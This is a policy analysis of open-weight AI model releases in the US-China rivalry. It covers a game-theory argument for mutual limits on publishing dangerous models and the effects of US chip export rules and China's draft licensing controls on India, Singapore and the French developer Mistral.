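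Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that the United States should do more to support open models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Most governments, universities and startups cannot afford to train a leading model, so they will build on whatever open models are available. If the United States restricted its own, those users would turn to Chinese ones. The article acknowledges that downloads don't necessarily lead to products or revenue. It offers little on how to handle an American open model that is good at hacking, which would be just as useful to criminals as a Chinese one.

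Competition from American open-weight models would affect Chinese companies and the Chinese government differently. In Habibi's analysis, a company keeps its model closed when it is well ahead of the best open alternative. A strong free model from Nvidia would shrink that lead and make it harder for Alibaba or Moonshot to charge for theirs, so both would have more reason to publish their weights. Chinese developers could also retrain the American model, as they did with Llama, which would save scarce compute.

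Beijing, however, would gain less influence from each release, since foreign ministries and startups would have a good alternative. Cheap American models would also keep prices down without China's help, and Kotasthane and colleagues expect that to be one of the conditions under which Beijing would restrict open release. A successful American program could therefore lead to more Chinese releases while companies decide what to release, but fewer if the government takes over those decisions.

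### Mutual limits on the most dangerous models

The United States and China could also agree not to allow anyone to publish models above a certain level of danger. Whether they would keep the agreement depends partly on how much harm they expect from criminals. Suppose a state that publishes a dangerous model gains 4 units in customers and influence, and the other state loses 2. Suppose also that criminals do 5 units of harm to each country once either model is public. The table gives the result for one state.

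| This state's choice (illustration) | The other withholds | The other publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | −7 |
| Publish | −1 | −3 |

If the other state withholds its model, this state does best to withhold too. If the other publishes, criminals have already done their damage, and this state might as well publish and compete for customers. Both want the agreement, but only if each trusts the other to keep it. If criminals did only 3 units of harm, publishing would be better for each state whether the other withheld (1 rather than 0) or published (−1 rather than −5), although both would end up worse off than if neither had published. An agreement would then need penalties as well as trust.

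Breaches would be easier to detect than under most arms control agreements, because publishing a model is a public act. But they would be impossible to reverse, and a government could claim that a deliberate release was a leak. The two countries would need a shared test of what counts as dangerous, and neither may want to show the other its best methods for measuring hacking ability. They would also have to deal with models from other countries.

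The terms would favor the state with more chips. If both sides could still offer hosted access to dangerous models, American companies could serve customers worldwide while Chinese companies ran short of capacity. China would probably want something in return, most likely better access to chips. The November rule reduces that access, though Washington could offer to relax it.

The talks between the United States and China do not seem to have reached limits on releasing weights, though the governments may have discussed weights in private. The channel they have been discussing for reporting AI incidents could help contain an attack that used an open model, but it would not limit what either country's companies release. China has a draft licensing system that it could use to carry out an agreement on weights, while the United States has just deleted its only export category for them.

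### India and Singapore as recipients

Most countries have few chips and no leading laboratory, so they depend on models that others publish. Open weights let their companies control a model locally without paying to train one. Indian businesses build on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In 2025 Sarvam, a Bengaluru company, made a model for Indian languages by retraining one of Mistral's. AI Singapore, a government-backed program, has built versions of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

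Using several base models protects against losing any one of them. The most valuable parts of a project like SEA-LION are probably its collection of regional text and its tests of how well a model handles local languages. If Alibaba stopped publishing model weights, AI Singapore could reuse both with another base model. Retraining would cost far less than training a model from scratch.

Controlling a model's weights doesn't give a country control of the chips, and the November rule worsens this problem for Singapore. BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to or within Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion to China high there. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the four Southeast Asian countries have been major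 hubs for compute headed for China or rented by Chinese laboratories. According to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 on servers in Thailand.

Buyers headquartered in the United States do not need this license if their supplier reports the shipments each month. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean bank can. A bank that wants to run K3 on its own chips may end up renting chips from an American company instead, losing part of the independence that open weights offered. India is not one of the five countries, but BIS can add others.

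Recipients also bear the cyber risk of releases they had no say in. A developer or government deciding whether to publish a model has little reason to consider the harm to an Indian hospital. India and Singapore can't prevent a release, but they could ask for advance warning, or for early access like the access Anthropic gave organizations abroad through Project Glasswing. China wants these countries to use its models, which gives them some leverage.

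### How China's draft controls affect these countries

Before October, a country that relied on Chinese models mainly had to worry that the companies would stop publishing for commercial reasons. Now the government may also be able to stop them. An Indian company could keep running the models it has, as Shivam points out, but its access to future models above the thresholds is uncertain.

The table compares the ways a company in either country might obtain a strong model, on the assumption that China adopts the draft unchanged.

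| Way of getting the model | How Washington could interfere | How Beijing could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| American hosted model | By ordering the provider to cut off foreigners, as in June 2026 | No direct way |
| Chinese hosted model | By sanctioning the developer | Outside the draft controls |
| Chinese open weights on an American cloud | By restricting hosting, an option it has considered | By delaying the automatic license for new weights |
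| Chinese open weights on the company's own chips | By refusing a chip license, in Singapore's case | By delaying the automatic license for new weights |
| Chinese model that the developer installs privately | By refusing a chip license, in Singapore's case | By refusing an ordinary license |

Open weights are still the most secure of these once a company has downloaded them, because neither government can take them back. The draft would most harm customers who want the developer's help. For example, a bank that needs Zhipu's engineers to install a new model on its servers would have to wait for an ordinary license. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that compliance could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud providers. He also thinks it is unclear how the promised automatic licenses would work.

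An old copy also loses value as other models improve. If cyber abilities kept improving at the rate AISI estimated early in 2026, a country that received no new models for a year would face attackers whose tools could handle tasks almost six times as long as its own tools could. Keeping the weights would protect its data and existing software, but not its ability to keep up with attackers.

The draft therefore makes a second supplier more valuable, even one whose models are somewhat worse. It may also make recipients more politically cautious, because China has promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. A country could join to protect its supply even if it did not prefer Chinese standards. Washington's reversals on the Diffusion Rule and foreign access to Fable encourage the same caution.

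### Mistral as a smaller producer

France, unlike India and Singapore, has a company that trains large models from scratch and publishes many of them, Mistral. It released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 under a license that permits commercial use. The model has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fit on nine H100s, compared with 20 for K3, so many more organizations could run it themselves.

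Mistral trained the model on about 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. That is only four times BIS's threshold for renting to Chinese companies, which counts an H200 the same as an H100. A smaller producer can evidently build a useful open model without an American-scale data center. But it needs access to American chips, and it cannot match the number of models that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu together release.

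Mistral's commercial position resembles Zhipu's. It cannot outspend OpenAI, but it can offer control to customers who do not want their data on American servers. Free Chinese models threaten that business because a French company can also run Qwen on its own machines. China's draft controls could help Mistral by making the supply of the best Chinese models less certain, though the effect may be small if Beijing grants automatic licenses quickly. Mistral has also kept some of its own models closed.

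The American rule could affect producers like Mistral in a way BIS may not have intended. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it requires a license when a company uses rented chips to train models that it then provides to Chinese companies. Anyone in China can download an open model, so if BIS counted publication as providing the model to Chinese companies, a European startup that rented a large cluster might need an American license to release its weights. That reading would conflict with the usual treatment of public technology, and BIS could rule it out before the comment period ends in January.
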